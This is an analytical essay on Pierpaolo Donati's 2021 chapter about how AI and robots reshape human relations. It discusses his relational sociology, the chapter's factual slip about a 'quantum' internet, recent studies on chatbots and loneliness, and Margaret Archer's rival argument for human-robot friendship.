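# Pierpaolo Donati's "Impact of AI/Robotics on Human Relations: Co-evolution Through Hybridisation"

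## What is the chapter, and where does it stand in the Vatican academies' volume?

"Impact of AI/Robotics on Human Relations: Co-evolution Through Hybridisation" is a 2021 book chapter by the Italian sociologist Pierpaolo Donati. It is about what happens to people's relations with one another when digital machines become part of them. Donati holds that this matters more than what the machines themselves are, and that some mixtures of people and machines make social life more human while others alienate the people in them. The chapter appeared in *Robotics, AI, and Humanity*, an open-access Springer volume that von Braun, Archer and colleagues (2021) edited after a conference of two Vatican academies.

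Donati was born in 1946 in a small town near Bologna. He studied physics for two years before turning to the study of society, and made his career at the University of Bologna. The Barcelona university UIC, in its profile *Dr. Pierpaolo Donati* (2017), lists his subjects as citizenship, civil society and welfare policy, and calls him a proponent of "relational sociology". He has belonged to the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences since 1997, according to the Social Trends Institute, and the academy was one of the conference's two hosts. One of the chapter's main ideas comes from *The Relational Subject* (2015), which he wrote with the British sociologist Margaret Archer. Archer is also one of the volume's four editors, and in her own chapter she defends the idea of friendship between humans and robots, which Donati thinks unlikely.

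### The conference and the book

The Pontifical Academy of Sciences and the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences held the conference on 16 and 17 May 2019 at the Casina Pio IV, inside Vatican City. They had already held one there on the power and limitations of AI in December 2016, and another on AI and democracy in March 2018. Gomes (2019) reported for Vatican News, in *Vatican conference on robotics and artificial intelligence*, that the organisers thought medicine, employment, transport, farming and warfare had each received plenty of attention. They wanted a picture of how the changes in these fields connect.

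In their announcement, which the Catholic medical federation FIAMC reposted, the organisers list "person-robot relations and the implications for society" among the topics and ask speakers to consider differences between rich and poor countries, urban and rural areas, and young and old people. Donati's chapter fits the topic but hardly touches those differences. He writes about "society" and "the human person" so generally that it makes little difference whether the person lives in Milan or in rural Kenya. The organisers also list robots' identity and rights, which Donati would rather leave to others to discuss.

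The book has 22 chapters, counting the editors' introduction. Part I covers the foundations of AI and machine consciousness, Part II covers work, farming, services and poverty, and Part III covers armed conflict. Donati's chapter is number 18 and starts on page 213, in the middle of Part IV, which is on interactions between humans and robots. It follows chapters in that part by Marcelo Sánchez Sorondo on the robot as an instrument, Archer on friendship, Wolfgang Schröder on robot rights and Laurence Devillers on machines that detect emotions. After it, Aurelie Clodic and Rachid Alami analyse a person and a robot stacking four blocks together, and the remaining chapters cover responsibility, regulation and the economy. Part IV moves roughly from what a robot is to what to do about robots, and Donati tries to connect the two through sociology.

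### The question

Donati opens with a 2019 French debate about robots in homes for the elderly, which ended with someone asking, "can the human relationship be the product of our technological feats?" He is more interested in how a robot changes the relationships around it than in whether it understands the resident or only behaves as if it did. If a robot keeps an old woman company in the afternoons, her daughter may visit less often because her mother is no longer alone, or she may stay longer because the robot has done the chores and the two of them can talk. The family's relationships differ between these cases, even though the robot is the same, as is its inner life, if it has one.

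The chapter is about the kind of society that results when machines enter human relations on a large scale. Donati calls this process hybridisation, meaning the entanglement of digital machines, their ways of operating, and human elements in social practices. He first asks how relations between people differ from relations between people and machines, and how the two come to mix. He then asks how this affects institutions and organisations.

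Donati says he is "not so interested" in whether robots can be human, but it would be fairer to say that he treats the question as settled and moves on to what interests him more. The first half of his task needs an answer, and his is that robots cannot form a "we" with people, because their minds and bodies are different in kind from ours. Much of what he later says about good and bad mixtures rests on this answer.

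### The starting point in *Laudato si'*

Donati places all this within *Laudato si'*, Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) on care for the environment. Its central idea is "integral ecology", the idea that nature, technology, the economy and social life are so closely connected that nobody can repair one of them alone. Donati takes from it the claims that people cannot heal their relationship with nature without healing their relationships with each other, and that the ecological and social crises are a single crisis.

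Donati thinks that if digital technology damages how people live together, better technology will not be enough to repair the damage. He gives no example here, but a comparable case would be a mine that poisons a village's river for years because the relations between the owners, the officials and the villagers meant that nobody had to listen to the villagers. Filtering the water would be worthwhile, but it would leave those relations unchanged.

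He then gives priority to human relations and the idea of the human being that goes with them, calling them the "root" of a crisis that distorts science, the economy and politics in turn. In his view, the social includes the economic and the technological, but not the reverse. This priority does not follow from the claim that everything is related, which would equally allow one to start from the economy, as many social theorists have. Donati gives his reason only at the end of the chapter, where he argues that only society, which consists of relations, can make a human being human, and that neither the physical world nor the artificial one can. This premise belongs more to his sociology than to Catholic teaching, and a reader with no interest in encyclicals can still accept or reject it.

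The encyclical and the chapter also both draw on the priest and philosopher Romano Guardini. Gomes recalls that Francis quotes Guardini, who complained that technology had grown without a matching growth in responsibility, values and conscience. Donati takes a more technical idea from Guardini, that of a "polar opposition", a pair of opposites that belong together. He applies it to the digital and the analogue and to the real and the fictitious.

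### The vocabulary

Four terms carry most of the argument, and Donati uses them as if his readers knew them already.

Donati's relational sociology treats society as made of relations, which have effects of their own beyond the individuals in them. In his words, society "is" relationships and does not merely "have" them. For example, if two parents stop speaking to each other, their child's life at home changes even if each parent is as kind to the child as before. An observer who studied the mother and father separately could miss the cause, which lies in the relation between them. Donati contrasts this view with what he calls "relationist" sociology, which treats relations as only flows of interaction, with no lasting structure that could act back on people. François Dépelteau and Christopher Powell, who also work in relational sociology, have objected that Donati gives relations too solid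 a structure and loads them with moral values, which makes something fluid look rigid. Their objection matters here because the chapter sorts relations into humanising and alienating ones, which requires both the structure and the values.

A relational good exists only in a relation, and the people in that relation produce and enjoy it together. One example is the trust between two neighbours who keep each other's spare keys. Neither can own that trust alone or buy it, and they lose it if they fall out. A street lamp is also a shared good, but it is not relational in this sense, because it benefits even a resident who has never spoken to anybody on the street. A relational evil is a harm that likewise arises in a relation. In some offices, for example, colleagues copy their manager into every message so as to have proof later. Even if each of them is honest, the distrust between them makes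 everybody's work worse.

Morphogenesis is Archer's term for the process by which structure, culture and human action change one another over time. Structure means the positions people hold and the ties between them, and culture means their ideas, norms and symbols. When a family sets up a group chat, for example, everyone starts hearing from everyone daily, which is a change of structure. Soon they expect an answer within the hour, which is a change of culture. One sister finds this unbearable, mutes the chat and telephones on Sundays instead. Others copy her, so the next round starts with different ties and norms. The order in time is important in Archer's scheme because people act in circumstances they did not choose, and their actions create the circumstances for the next round. Donati needs such a scheme because he wants to say that machines change people without saying that they determine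 them. His own examples involve a robot introduced into a factory or a school class.

That leaves room for reflexivity, a person's inner deliberation about themselves in relation to their circumstances. Donati also calls it the internal conversation and, following Archer, gives it three voices. The "I" is the self talking now, the "Me" is what that self has done in the past, and the "You" is what it is willing to do in the future. For example, someone might wonder at midnight whether to leave their phone outside the bedroom. The Me scrolled until one o'clock the night before, and the You is willing to get up at six. The decision depends partly on how well the I takes both into account.

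Donati says networks and organisations have something similar, which he calls "reflectivity" to distinguish it. The footnote meant to explain the difference prints "reflexivity" both times, so the reader has to work it out from the main text. The slip is small, but the chapter is generally hard to follow, and readers who get lost may not be at fault.

Together, the terms outline his argument that machines enter a cycle of morphogenesis, people respond to them with more or less reflexivity, and relational goods or relational evils result.

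### What the editors make of it

In their introduction, the volume's editors, von Braun and colleagues, summarise the chapter in a paragraph that follows Donati's own abstract closely, with some odd changes. Donati's key term is the Digital Technological Matrix (DTM), which means the cultural code behind digital technology together with the devices built from it. The editors call it the "Digital Technological Mix" and explain it as a hybridisation of the human and the nonhuman. This may have begun as a typing error, but it alters the theory, because Donati thinks the matrix causes hybridisation, while the editors equate the two. They also leave out the cultural code, and so lose his claim that the machines bring a way of seeing the world with them.

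In their introduction, the editors also soften Donati's question. He asks to what extent hybridisation promotes human dignity "or puts human dignity at risk", whereas they ask how the "Mix" can promote it. This makes the chapter sound more optimistic than it is.

The editors later compare Donati with Kai-Fu Lee, whose chapter closes the book. Lee proposes a "social investment stipend", which would use wealth generated by AI to pay people who do care work, community service or education. The editors write that Lee "shares Donati's vision of a system that provides for all members of society". Donati's chapter describes no such system, and it proposes no stipend, tax or redistribution scheme. The closest it comes is a remark that new technologies can free people for work in education, social assistance, health and culture, and a line near the beginning about development that leaves nobody behind.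 Both Lee and Donati value care, but Lee has a plan to pay for it, while Donati is concerned with how people and machines work together within an organisation.

The editors come closer to Donati in a general section on human and social relations, though they do not name him there. They describe "hybridization processes" between human and artificial features of relationships, and hope that research will show how to produce "those relational goods that realize a virtuous human fulfillment". Donati uses nearly the same phrase in his conclusion, "those relational goods that lead to a virtuous human fulfilment", which can hardly be a coincidence.

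It is less clear how the editors came to use the phrase. In a footnote they say they drew partly on the concluding statement of the 2019 conference, and they thank the participants for contributing to it. Donati may have put the phrase into the statement, the editors may have taken it from his chapter, or Archer, who knew his work well, may have written the passage herself. The book did draw on the academies' statements elsewhere. The Pontifical Academy of Sciences warned in its *Final Statement of the Workshop* (2016) that automation could have consequences that "may ultimately challenge the place of humans in society", and the editors use the same words in their introduction. It is a reasonable guess that Donati's vocabulary reached the book in the same way. The editors use it for a milder purpose than he does. They call for more research on what happens when organisations delegate tasks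 to AI, whereas Donati already wants managers and designers to change how the machines work.

The editors write that the book offers no unanimous position on robot consciousness or on "a robotic form of personhood", and that they meant to bring the different positions together. Most contributors deny that robots can be persons. Some doubt that "command and control" is the right model for dealing with them, and others ask whether something like "electronic citizenship" should be considered. Donati agrees with the majority because he thinks a person is an "individual-in-relation" and a robot cannot take part in the kind of relation he means. Sánchez Sorondo instead denies robots personhood because they have no spiritual soul, while Schröder thinks their moral status is a choice for human beings to make.

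## How, on Donati's account, do people and machines change each other?

Donati applies Archer's cycle of morphogenesis to machines. The Digital Technological Matrix (DTM) drives the cycle, and he uses that term in two senses.

### The digital matrix

In the cultural sense, the DTM is a symbolic code, a set of symbols and rules through which people see the world and interpret events. Engineers use this code to build digital devices, which then help people, act for them or come between them. In the structural sense, the DTM is the whole stock of digital technology, including computers, networks and robots. Donati calls the code "software" and the devices "hardware", and he holds that the hardware occupies positions in society much as people do. A self-checkout till, for example, takes the place of a cashier. The software, in his sense, includes both the till's program and the idea that paying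 for groceries is an exchange of data that needs no conversation.

Donati compares the digital code with money, drawing on the American sociologist Talcott Parsons, who treated money, power, influence and commitment to values as general media of social life. A hospital can get a nurse to work on Christmas Day by paying her extra, ordering her, persuading her or appealing to her sense of duty. Donati thinks that in modern society the other media became subordinate to money. He thinks symbols of every kind, including life and death, justice and injustice, and worthy and unworthy, are now subordinate to the digital code in the same way. Credit scoring would be an example, though he does not mention it, because a bank manager who once judged whether a customer was honest now reads a score.

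The comparison works well for this kind of translation, but money also motivates people because they can spend it, and ones and zeros don't motivate them in that way. The bank also uses its scores to make money, so in this case the code is a means of making money. Donati writes that money "still is" the dominant medium of modern society and that the code dominates the society now replacing it, but he does not work out which dominates when both are involved.

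Donati's larger claim is that the DTM tends to replace religious and moral world-views. He holds that every great culture has a matrix that deals with ultimate questions, such as where the world comes from and what people are for. Donati (2019), in *The dream of transcending the human through the digital matrix*, calls such a matrix "theological", but doesn't mean the doctrines of any particular faith. In the older matrices a supernatural reality created and sustains the world, while in the digital one humanity and the cosmos evolve indefinitely and without a goal.

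His two main examples are books by the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Harari imagines a future in which people pursue immortality, bliss and divinity, machines make most of them economically useless, and a new religion replaces humanism. Floridi calls human beings "Nature's beautiful glitch". Donati objects that this description turns a being with a purpose in God's plan into a random product of evolution.

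Two authors are weak evidence for what a society believes. The idea that evolution has no purpose also long predates computers, since Darwin's readers were arguing about it in the 1860s. And a care assistant can use a tablet all day and still pray in the evening. Donati partly allows for this, because he calls his claim a trend and grants that several matrices coexist in any society, but he thinks the digital one has an inbuilt tendency to dominate. He is more emphatic in *Being Human in a Virtual Society* (Donati, 2024), where he describes a future in which digital logic replaces analogue thinking and people come to regard what once seemed real as imagination.

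### The cycle

Donati draws the cycle as two columns, one for culture and one for structure, with human agency (people's capacity to act) between them. Each column begins with a set of conditions (T1), moves through people's interactions under those conditions (T2 to T3) and ends in a hybrid (T4), an arrangement or way of thinking that mixes human and digital elements.

A cycle can begin in either structure or culture. When a robot arrives in a factory or a school class, the change begins in structure, because the people there now have different positions and ties. Their interactions change, and a structural hybrid results. This affects the people, who then change the culture. When people adopt new software, the change begins in culture and reaches the structure through them. In each case, people are passive towards the side where the change began and active towards the other.

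As an imaginary example, a home for the elderly, the setting of the French debate that opens the chapter, acquires a companion robot. At T1 the residents, staff and families have settled positions, and one care assistant spends the hour after lunch talking with residents in the lounge. The manager gives that hour to the robot, which plays songs and asks people about their childhoods. From T2 to T3 the residents get used to talking to it, the assistant spends the hour with people who cannot leave their beds, and a son who always telephones at that time finds that his father would rather talk later. By T4 the home has a structural hybrid, an afternoon routine that depends on the robot, and the manager can no longer switch the robot off without finding another assistant.

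So far the residents and staff have mostly adapted, which is the passive side of their agency. They exercise the active side when they then change the home's culture. The assistants may begin to say that a resident "has had her company for today", as they would say she has had her pills. Or they may notice that residents laugh together about the robot's mistakes, and start using the robot to draw in people who have barely spoken for months.

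The next cycle might begin in culture. The manager adopts software that turns the robot's recordings into a daily "engagement score" for each resident, so at T1 the home has a new symbol for a good day. From T2 to T3 the assistants discuss the scores at shift changes, and families ask about them. By T4 there is a cultural hybrid, an idea of well-being based partly on the staff's judgement and partly on the software. The assistants are passive towards this hybrid if they start to worry about a woman who has always liked sitting quietly. They become active towards the structure when they move the chairs, or send a colleague to spend more time with residents who have low scores.

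Donati adds that the connection between the cultural and structural changes, which he labels ρ, can range from complete harmony to outright contradiction. For example, if an assistant trained to sit with the dying but now spends her afternoons charging the robot and wheeling it about, her ideas about her work conflict with her position.

The cycle is useful for deciding what to examine. A home evaluating its robot might otherwise ask only whether the residents like it. But the cycle does not predict what the home would find, since it would fit whether the son telephoned less or visited more. Donati is also ambivalent about agency. He insists that people have an autonomous role, yet he writes that hybridisation relies on their going along with it, either with little reflexivity or with reflexivity that itself depends on the DTM. Much then depends on how people reflect on the machine, and Donati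 distinguishes five modes of doing so.

### What mixes, and by which paths

According to Donati, hybridisation blends the real with the fictitious and the analogue with the digital. He treats these as separate pairs, so "digital" does not mean "unreal". If a hacker uses a false Facebook profile to spread an invented story, the events never happened, but the story is real in that it has effects. Donati combines the two pairs to get four types of relation.

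| | Real | Fictitious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Analogue** | Face-to-face relationships between people | "Games of relationships" |
| **Digital** | Digital relations that replace face-to-face ones | Simulated relations |

Donati does not explain the games, but two children playing doctor and patient seems to fit. The care-home robot presumably belongs with the simulated relations. He accepts that social robots, as pseudo-persons, can have "quasi-social relationships" with their users, but he does not accept this for other devices.

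Donati has trouble keeping the two pairs apart. He says that an analogue code implies a correspondence between a message and what is true, and elsewhere he links the analogue with reality and the digital with fiction. But a handwritten letter can contain lies, and a digital thermometer can be accurate. If analogue means truthful, the table has one distinction instead of two. His wording for real digital relations also implies that they replace face-to-face ones. A grandmother's video call with a grandson in Australia may replace nothing, because they would otherwise not see each other until Christmas. Whether digital relations replace face-to-face ones or add to them is an empirical question.

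Donati also describes a person as a natural being (with a body, a mind and a moral conscience), a user of technologies and a social subject. Four paths connect these:

- **Body and technology.** Medicine provides his examples, such as devices that help repair a damaged organ. Those involved often pay no attention to the patient's social relations, though Donati says that these are always present.
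- **Technology and social life.** Here he quotes the sentence "I do not use the blog; I am the blog". The blogger began by using a blog to communicate and now identifies with it. The blog's way of working has entered the blogger's internal conversation, and the body and its history drop out of it.
- **Body and social life.** Donati's examples are families of elderly people who do not use digital technology, and volunteers who care for the poor without any technological tools. No hybridisation occurs here.
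- **All three together.** This is the normal condition of institutions and organisations, where technology mediates between people's bodies and minds and their social life. The results depend on the network of relations around them.

The care home, like nearly everything else, is on the last path. A resident's hearing aid connects her body with technology, but it also changes her social life when it lets her follow her neighbour's jokes again. Even the volunteers who do without technology probably arrange their visits by telephone. The first three paths are best read as simplifications that each isolate one connection. The blogger is the most interesting case because it shows Donati's worry about identity most clearly, but we cannot infer from a single sentence by an unnamed blogger how common such identification is.

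### The quantum network

Donati says the "most relevant" thing about his diagram of the cycle is that human agency loses its material character. He attributes this to AIs that operate through "the quantum network (the internet)", where information travels as qubits. On his account, relations that follow classical physics therefore mix with virtual relations that follow quantum physics.

This is false. The internet carries ordinary bits, each a 0 or a 1, as pulses of light, electrical signals or radio waves. A qubit can be in a combination of 0 and 1 until someone measures it, and physicists send qubits over specialised, mostly experimental networks. The lasers and transistors in ordinary equipment depend on quantum physics, but the messages they carry are still made of bits. A few pages earlier, Donati himself describes the digital code as binary sequences of 0 and 1. In a footnote he points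 to Alexander Wendt's theory that consciousness is a large-scale quantum phenomenon, and to Douglas Porpora's criticism of it, but even if the theory is right, it would not change how data travels over the internet.

The cycle does not depend on the quantum claim. A robot can take over an assistant's hour in the lounge whatever the physics of its internet connection. Donati could also make his point about bodies in ordinary terms, since a son on a video call cannot hold his father's hand. But without the quantum claim, he loses a physical reason to think that virtual relations are alien to face-to-face ones and "contaminate" them, so he needs evidence that they do.

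### The evidence of harm

Donati says that qualitative and quantitative research supports his account, and lists five points. He names a source for only one of them, the British neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, who suggested in a 2009 book that computer games and short online messages threaten both our brains and our social structures by displacing reading. For another point, he puts "we expect more from technology and less from each other" in quotation marks without a reference, though it is nearly word for word the subtitle of Sherry Turkle's book *Alone Together*. Elsewhere he cites Greenfield's later book *Mind Change* for the claim that the way technologies operate seriously influences the brain and the mind.

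Greenfield's claims were controversial well before Donati used them. Vaughan Bell, Dorothy Bishop and Andrew Przybylski, who between them work on mental health, child development and the psychology of digital technology, criticised them in the BMJ in 2015. They complained that she had made her claims mainly in the media and had not submitted them to peer review, despite repeated calls. They also thought she often confused correlation with causation and relied too much on anecdotes and poor studies. They cited research in which teenagers' use of social networks strengthened their existing friendships.

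Technology changes the brain, as do learning the piano and moving to a new town, so the change alone is no sign of harm. Donati also follows the philosopher Catherine Malabou in praising the brain's plasticity as the essential difference between humans and robots. He needs a separate argument for why plasticity is a danger when the influence is digital, and Greenfield's books are a weak basis for one.

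### Do chatbots displace human contact?

Better evidence has appeared since 2021, mostly about chatbots. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, November 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third of them had used AI as a companion, and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. They generally described digital friendships as an addition to in-person ones, which counts against the wording of Donati's table. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier than the rest, but Gallup's researchers could not determine whether loneliness led them to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explained both.

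A large randomised experiment by researchers at MIT and OpenAI leaves much the same uncertainty. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss either anything they liked, a daily personal topic or a daily impersonal one. People who talked for longer each day ended up lonelier (a coefficient of 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4) and socialised less with others (−0.05 on a scale from 0 to 5), after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so this is a correlation. Someone having a bad month might both see fewer friends and talk more to ChatGPT.

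Fang and colleagues' experiment also had no group that went without a chatbot. On average, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, and the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could be responsible. The experiment is better suited to comparing kinds of chatbot than to measuring how chatbots affect people's social lives.

Longer studies help a little. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse*, a review on the website of the app Veisund, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which heavier use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later, and loneliness predicted heavier use. Donati's cycle would lead one to look for this kind of loop, but a third factor, such as a divorce, could cause both.

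To establish cause and effect, researchers need to decide at random who uses a chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, did this with 183 people, who either chatted with the companion app Replika or played word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships, though with 183 people the experiment could easily have missed a small one. Within the Replika group, people who wanted company more tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported that it had a larger effect on their relationships, whether good or bad. This fits Donati's view that a machine's effects depend on how people understand their relation to it. But the researchers did not assign participants their view of the chatbot, so this part of the result is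 again a correlation.

The strongest evidence of displacement comes from an experiment in which people gave up AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by about 0.10 standard deviations, and had more in-person interactions, by about 0.18. They were still less lonely two weeks after the experiment ended. They did not report being happier in general, and their working hours did not change.

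Of these people, 84% said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, so most were not looking to it for company. When it was gone, some asked relatives for recipes or tried out ideas on colleagues. This supports the structural half of Donati's account fairly well, because ChatGPT had taken a position that a mother or a colleague used to occupy, and relations changed around it without anybody becoming attached to it or adopting a new view of the cosmos. Somebody who no longer needs to call home for a recipe may be a better guide to the problem than the blogger who has merged with a blog.

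The effect on loneliness is small, and there are reasons for caution. Zhao and colleagues relied on participants' reports of their own social lives, and the participants knew whether they had given up AI. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with only 74% of the one-day group. Of the two-week participants who completed it, 81% had fully followed the rules. All participants had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, an offer that people who depend heavily on it might refuse. In the two-week group, 42% described little or no change in their social interactions.

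The result could be different in a care home, because someone who loses ChatGPT can usually ask a friend instead, while a resident who loses the robot may have nobody to talk to until supper. Finding out whether the robot keeps families away would require placing robots in a random selection of homes and comparing the number of family visits with that in the other homes.

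## How does Donati tell good hybridisation from alienating hybridisation?

Even after such an experiment, a care home would have to decide how to interpret the number of visits. If families came less often but stayed longer and quarrelled less, the robot may have done them good. In his conclusion, Donati proposes a criterion for such cases. Technology mediates between people's social life and their minds and bodies, and he would judge it by whether it helps them produce relational goods that lead to human fulfilment, or relational evils.

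A companion robot that is safe, reliable and popular could still fail Donati's test if it has led residents to stop talking to one another. A robot could also pass even though everybody dislikes it, if two strangers have become friends by complaining about it. The result also depends on the home, so the same model could be humanising in one and alienating in another.

### Five ways of reflecting on a machine

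Two such homes differ partly in how people think about the machine. Donati distinguishes five modes of reflexivity. The last column of the table applies them to the care assistants in the earlier example, whose software gives each resident a daily "engagement score".

| Mode | How the person relates to the machine | A care assistant and the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Machine-dependent** | Identifies with the digital code | Thinks she has had a good day if the scores went up |
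| **Independent** | Uses the machine as a simple tool | Reads the score as she would read a thermometer, and judges for herself how people are |
| **Critical** | Keeps rethinking what the machine is for | Notices that quiet residents score badly, and persuades her colleagues to use the robot differently |
| **Impeded** | Is absorbed in a routine with the machine | Enters and checks scores all day and never gets round to thinking about them |
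| **Fractured** | Mixes digital and analogue ways of thinking haphazardly | Trusts the score on Monday and ignores it on Tuesday, for no particular reason |

The first and fourth modes are hard to tell apart because the person identifies with the machine in both. The most likely difference is that the assistant in the first mode has adopted the score as her standard, while the assistant in the fourth is too busy to have any standard.

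Donati favours the critical mode, which he also calls meta-reflexivity. He explains it through the British mathematician George Spencer-Brown's idea of "re-entry", which here means applying a distinction again to the results of earlier actions. The sister who muted the family's group chat and telephoned on Sundays did something like this. After weeks of messages, she went back to the difference between digital and analogue contact and changed how she used both. Donati is slightly more cautious in a reworked version of the chapter in *Transcending Modernity with Relational Thinking* (2021). He writes there that a person who reflects in this way "can redefine the purpose of interaction", whereas in the original chapter she does so continually.

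Thinking hard about a machine does not guarantee a good result. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to court lonely widowers may think very carefully about what it is for. An assistant may see exactly what is wrong with the engagement score but have no power to change it, which is why Donati considers the reflectivity of the organisation as well as the reflexivity of its members.

### Three kinds of society

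Donati also sketches three scenarios for society as a whole. In the adaptive scenario, a society has no prior goals for its technology. It takes up new devices opportunistically, by trial and error, and develops controls to limit the harms that emerge. In the turbulent scenario, people welcome every kind of hybrid as progress. They think it normal to treat robots as human and to rebuild human bodies with machinery, and they share no moral norms from which to object. In the relationally steered scenario, people try to tell humanising hybrids from the rest, and makers and users design technology together so that it enriches human relations without absorbing or replacing them.

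He prefers the third, though he admits that it is "much harder to pursue than harm reduction". He objects that harm reduction gives a society nothing to aim at. For example, a care home could correct every reported fault in its robots, so that they never injured, deceived or upset a resident, and still end up with contented residents who each sit alone in a room talking to a robot.

The strength of this point depends on what counts as a harm. If losing the company of one's neighbours is a harm, a home committed to harm reduction would try to prevent it. Harm reduction also has an advantage that Donati does not discuss. People who disagree about the good life can usually agree that a robot should not drop anyone. A steered society would also need plenty of trial and error, because designers rarely know beforehand how a robot will affect conversation in a lounge.

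### The robot goalkeeper

Donati asks how a football team would change if its goalkeeper were a robot that could stop every shot, and what would happen if both teams had one. He leaves both questions unanswered, but his criterion can help with them.

A team with a robot goalkeeper that saves every shot cannot lose. Its defenders can all go forward, and they no longer need to cover for one another, shout warnings or console a goalkeeper after a mistake. If both teams have such a robot, every match ends nil–nil and penalty shoot-outs can't settle it. By Donati's criterion, this is alienating hybridisation, because although the players may still enjoy passing the ball, they have lost the shared attempt to win and much of what held them together as a team.

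But seven friends who play in the park might argue every week about who has to go in goal. A robot that saves about half their shots would pass Donati's test, because it would end the argument and let them all play, and so help them produce a relational good.

The first robot spoils the game because it is perfect, whether or not it has an inner life. A human goalkeeper who saved every shot would spoil it too. In both cases we can apply the criterion by looking at the human players, without deciding whether the robot belongs to the team. But Donati goes straight from his unanswered questions to the claim that no relational good can exist between humans and robots.

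### Can a robot share in a relational good?

Donati thinks the difference in kind between robots and people keeps a robot from being a "relational subject", one that can form a "we" and reflect on it. He thinks people who call a robot "my best friend" reduce friendship to communication. The same words can mean different things in different relationships, so an exchange of friendly words does not make a friendship.

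Donati follows Mathias Tistelgren on friendship, who holds that friends must be able to enter the friendship of their own free will. Friends also owe one another respect, which requires self-knowledge and a sense of oneself as a person. The point about free will is a good one, since a companion robot that a family has bought and switched on has had no chance to decline. But Donati concludes only that friendship with robots is "unlikely", because robots lack these capacities today and may never have them. This is much weaker than his claim that robots cannot be relational subjects.

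For the stronger claim, he appeals to supervenience, a philosophical term for a kind of dependence. He uses the usual definition, in which properties A supervene on properties B if two things cannot differ in A without differing in B. For example, the score of a football match supervenes on its goals, because two matches with the same goals must have the same score.

Donati argues that a human–robot relation must differ from a human–human one because the beings in it are different. But this doesn't follow from the definition, which guarantees only that beings with the same features will have relations with the same features. Beings with different features could still have the same kind of relation, just as two matches can both end 2–1 although different players scored at different times. In a footnote, Donati adds that the two relations would be equivalent if the robot were human. That is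 true, but they might also be equivalent if it is not.

So his conclusion has to rest on a separate premise, stated a little earlier, that the kind of relationship depends on the kind of subjects in it. This is plausible, since a parrot that has learned to say "I promise" has not made a promise. But people also differ from one another, and the premise leaves open which differences matter. If the ability to reflect on the relation is required, newborn babies are excluded too, yet few people would deny that a mother and her baby share a relational good. If being human is required, robots are excluded whether or not they are reflexive. Donati could reply that babies normally grow into relational subjects, but he would then have to show that no machine could become one, which he does not do.

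He also argues against the American philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, who held that a person is a being with a first-person perspective, meaning that it can think of its body and thoughts as its own. On her view, a person needs a body, but not necessarily a human one, so a machine that knew it was thinking could be a person. Donati objects that this leaves out how relations make us who we are, and that we also need the second-person and third-person perspectives. In the 2021 book, he calls her view "naïve" because other people influence our inner lives.

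Baker could accept that children need other people to acquire a first-person perspective, just as they do to learn a language, and still hold that this perspective makes them persons. Donati's objection shows at most that a machine would also need the right relations.

Donati denies robots all this but still grants them "quasi-social relationships" with their users. In his terms, an old man and his robot cannot produce a relational good together, but their relationship can affect the relational goods the man shares with his son. This is enough for the criterion to apply. A home can find out whether father and son still enjoy each other's company without settling what the robot is.

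### Archer's case for friendship

In the same volume, Archer argues that a human being and an AI robot could become friends. She shares much of Donati's theory, including the idea of relational goods, but she defines friendship by the trust, reciprocity and shared orientation towards joint activities that it produces, so what the friends are made of matters less. She also rejects the word "hybridity", because better food, and later prostheses and pacemakers, have been changing human bodies throughout recorded history. This objection does little to weaken Donati's argument, because his hybridisation is mainly about social practices.

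Archer first tries to remove three obstacles, one of which is that robots cannot tell right from wrong. She replies that regulations now govern much of human life too, and people obey them without believing in them. A driver may slow down for a speed camera only to avoid a fine, without feeling guilty about speeding. This argument may support accepting robots as colleagues, but it gives less support to accepting them as friends, since we would not think much of a friend who kept our secrets only to avoid a fine.

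Another obstacle is emotion. Archer regards emotions as commentaries on our concerns, and thinks we can have a concern without feeling any emotion about it. People keep spare light bulbs, for example, without feeling anything about them. Many people also cried at a photograph of a dead baby on an Aegean beach but did nothing for asylum seekers. She concludes that caring neither requires emotion nor follows from it.

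The example of the light bulbs is less convincing than that of the photograph. People buy light bulbs because they would dislike sitting in the dark, so feeling is still involved, though less directly. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a response to Archer's question about friendship, Morgan (2021) similarly argues that things matter to us largely because we are emotional beings. He distinguishes a robot that simulates caring from a being that cares, but thinks children who grow up with robots may come to treat the distinction as impolite.

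The last obstacle is consciousness. Archer describes reflexivity as an inner conversation in which we alternately speak and listen to ourselves, revising our words until they fit. She sees no reason why a robot that can speak, listen and correct its errors could not do the same. She quotes the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued that being conscious involves being aware of one's own responses. But that would show only that conscious beings monitor themselves, not that a machine which monitors itself is conscious, which is what Archer needs to show.

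Archer thinks all three obstacles involve the same mistake, asking what a robot can do alone. To show what can emerge between two partners, she imagines a researcher, Homer, and his robot assistant, Ali, studying a lethal tumour. At first Ali only computes. Its results cast doubt on some of Homer's hypotheses, and after a long discussion they agree that they need qualitative data, which Ali has no software to analyse. Ali reads reviews of the available programs and extends its own abilities. As Homer asks for more, Ali works out which skills it can adapt and which tasks are beyond it. By then, Archer says, Homer no longer commands Ali, and the two have become a "we".

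Working together is not enough for friendship, as she shows with an example from Paul Sheehy. Four prisoners who row a boat to freedom need one another, but they may never speak again once they land. Homer and Ali have to keep producing goods that benefit them both, so that trust grows and survives their failures. The friendship also has to extend beyond work. They cannot share a meal, but they could watch football and argue about tactics, or Ali could complain about how films portray robots. They could even produce relational evils together, for example by cheating at online gambling.

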